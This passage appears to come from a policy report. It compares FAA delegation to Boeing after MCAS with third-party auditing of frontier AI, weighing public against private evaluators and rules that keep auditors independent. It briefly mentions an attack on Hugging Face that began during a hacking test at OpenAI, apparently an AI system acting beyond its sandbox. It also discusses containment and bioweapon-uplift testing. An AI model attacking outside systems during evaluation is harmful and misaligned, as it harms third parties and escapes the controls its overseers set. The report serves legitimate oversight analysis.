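In October 2019, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the United States and nine other aviation jurisdictions, found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate. The supervising office had too few specialists, and some had limited experience with important technical aspects of the aircraft. The panel also saw signs of undue pressure on Boeing's delegates, who had to balance the FAA's requirements with the company's priorities.

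The House transportation committee reported in September 2020 that 39 per cent of the delegates who responded to an internal survey in 2016 had perceived potential undue pressure. It also found that several delegates knew that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a 2012 simulator session, a delay that Boeing considered potentially catastrophic. The committee found no evidence that these delegates told the FAA.

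The two problems made each other worse. An agency that no longer does difficult technical work finds it harder to keep people who can do it, and without them it cannot tell which work is safe to delegate. It then depends more on the delegates to be candid, while their employer has reasons to discourage candour. Boeing's designers and managers also made serious errors, and an FAA engineer might have missed the same fault, so delegation was not the only cause.

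Congress kept the delegation system but changed it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA now approves individual delegates and assigns its own advisers to them. Delegates can speak to the FAA directly, and managers who interfere with their work face civil penalties. Before delegating a safety assessment of a critical system, the FAA must check the assumptions about how pilots will react. Congress also authorised money for more technical staff.

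An expert panel required by the Act reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for retaliation against delegates, but that some remained, particularly in decisions about pay and furloughs.

AI auditors are more independent than Boeing's delegates, since they work for separate organisations. But a small evaluator with two large clients may be just as reluctant to displease one of them. The FAA's other problem is a closer match, because a state office that only reads redacted reports will not develop the skill to notice a bad audit. California has at least begun to hire. A co-author of the Carnegie report now works for its Office of Emergency Services.

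### Which tests a government should do itself

In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi, Kriecherbauer and colleagues (2024) studied nine auditing systems in other industries to work out who should examine advanced AI. They conclude that the case for a public body grows stronger as mistakes become more dangerous, the necessary information becomes more sensitive, and a company's claims cost more to verify.

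They would have public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings. Private auditors, supervised by officials, could review management and security and run tests that use only a model's inputs and outputs.

Three considerations favour having a public body test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. First, a government may know, from intelligence or old weapons programmes, at which stage people who try usually fail. Testers need this knowledge to tell a useful answer from a convincing but wrong one, and the test questions alone could reveal it. Second, verification is expensive, because a refusal may only mean that the testers asked badly. Third, a false reassurance could lead to thousands of deaths.

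The scientists can be contractors, however. Contractors run the American nuclear weapons laboratories for the government, and their staff hold security clearances. The government has to control the secrets and take responsibility for the conclusion, but it can pay a cleared contractor to run the test. State emergency agencies are poorly placed for this work because the relevant secrets are mostly federal. The federal government has not clearly taken it on either, since the classified tests in President Trump's June 2026 order cover only hacking.

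A routine audit of safety procedures is very different. Suppose a company's framework says that two executives must approve any wider internal use of a new model. The auditor samples 40 decisions and finds three with only one signature. The records contain few dangerous secrets, checking signatures takes little effort, and the company can correct the fault before the next audit. Private firms do similar work in other industries, so Illinois has chosen a sensible task for them.

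Hacking tests are harder to assign. A private evaluator can often run them through the model's ordinary interface, but the attack on Hugging Face began in such a test at OpenAI. Private testers therefore need strong containment as well as expertise, and someone in government has to be able to judge that containment. Stein and colleagues estimate that a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of public employees to audit advanced AI. Leaving the routine work to private firms would reduce that number, but the government would still need some staff of its own.

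### What private evaluators do better

Private bodies can often start sooner, because a state agency must consult, write rules and recruit through the civil service. METR published its investigation about six weeks after the Hugging Face attack, whereas California has until 2028 just to publish criteria for recognising evaluators. This comparison slightly overstates the private advantage, because METR had OpenAI's cooperation and did not have to treat every developer alike.

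Private evaluators can also pay more because they are not tied to a state's salary scale. People who can test frontier models can usually work for a developer instead. Some will accept less money for public service, as UK AISI's recruits have, but few state offices can offer them early access to unreleased models in return.

A private auditor can also examine a company once and reuse much of the work in several states, while separate state laboratories would each repeat it. SB 813 encourages this reuse by telling the California agency to accept substantially similar audits where practicable. Competing evaluators may try different methods, and one may find a fault that another's standard test would miss.

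But there are still few evaluators. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the audit's later start gives the field about a year and a half to build expertise. The White House Accord's deadline for hiring auditors, 31 December 2026, adds to demand a year before the audits start.

### Keeping evaluators independent

An evaluator that depends on the company it examines has a reason to be lenient. METR was not paid for its investigation at OpenAI, but it used about $400,000 of free credits from the company, according to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on the website of SB 813's author. Few non-profits could easily pay that themselves, so METR was not financially independent of OpenAI, though its report was still critical.

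The state laws contain several remedies.

- Illinois and California forbid payments that depend on the result. Illinois also bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other.
- California's auditors may not assess their own work, as they might if they had first designed a company's safety controls and then certified them.
- A person who held a relevant job at a company in the past 12 months may not work on its audit in California. Nor may anyone negotiate for a job there while the audit continues.
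- California protects auditors' employees who report misconduct by their own firm.

An earlier version of AB 1405 had a stricter job rule, which would have barred auditors from joining a company for 12 months after completing its audit. Under the final law, an auditor can apply for a job at a company within days of signing a favourable report on it. A long ban would have made auditing less attractive in a field where people change jobs often. Since work began on the Carnegie report, for example, one of its authors has joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. But even a ban of a few months would have weakened the incentive to write a favourable report in the hope of being hired.

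None of these rules stops the developer from choosing its auditor and replacing a strict one the next year. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues tested a remedy with industrial plants in Gujarat, India (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). Plants there normally hired and paid the firms that measured their pollution. The researchers instead assigned auditors to some plants at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some measurements. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution.

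Repeating a pollution measurement is easier than repeating a safety test of an AI model, and random assignment works poorly if only four or five evaluators are competent. The fund would still be practical. Once New York's law takes effect, the state will charge each large developer a share of its office's costs. Illinois could collect audit fees in the same way and choose the auditor itself. The Illinois emergency management agency must recommend any needed changes to the Act in its first annual report, due by 1 January 2029, when the state should have the first audits to examine.
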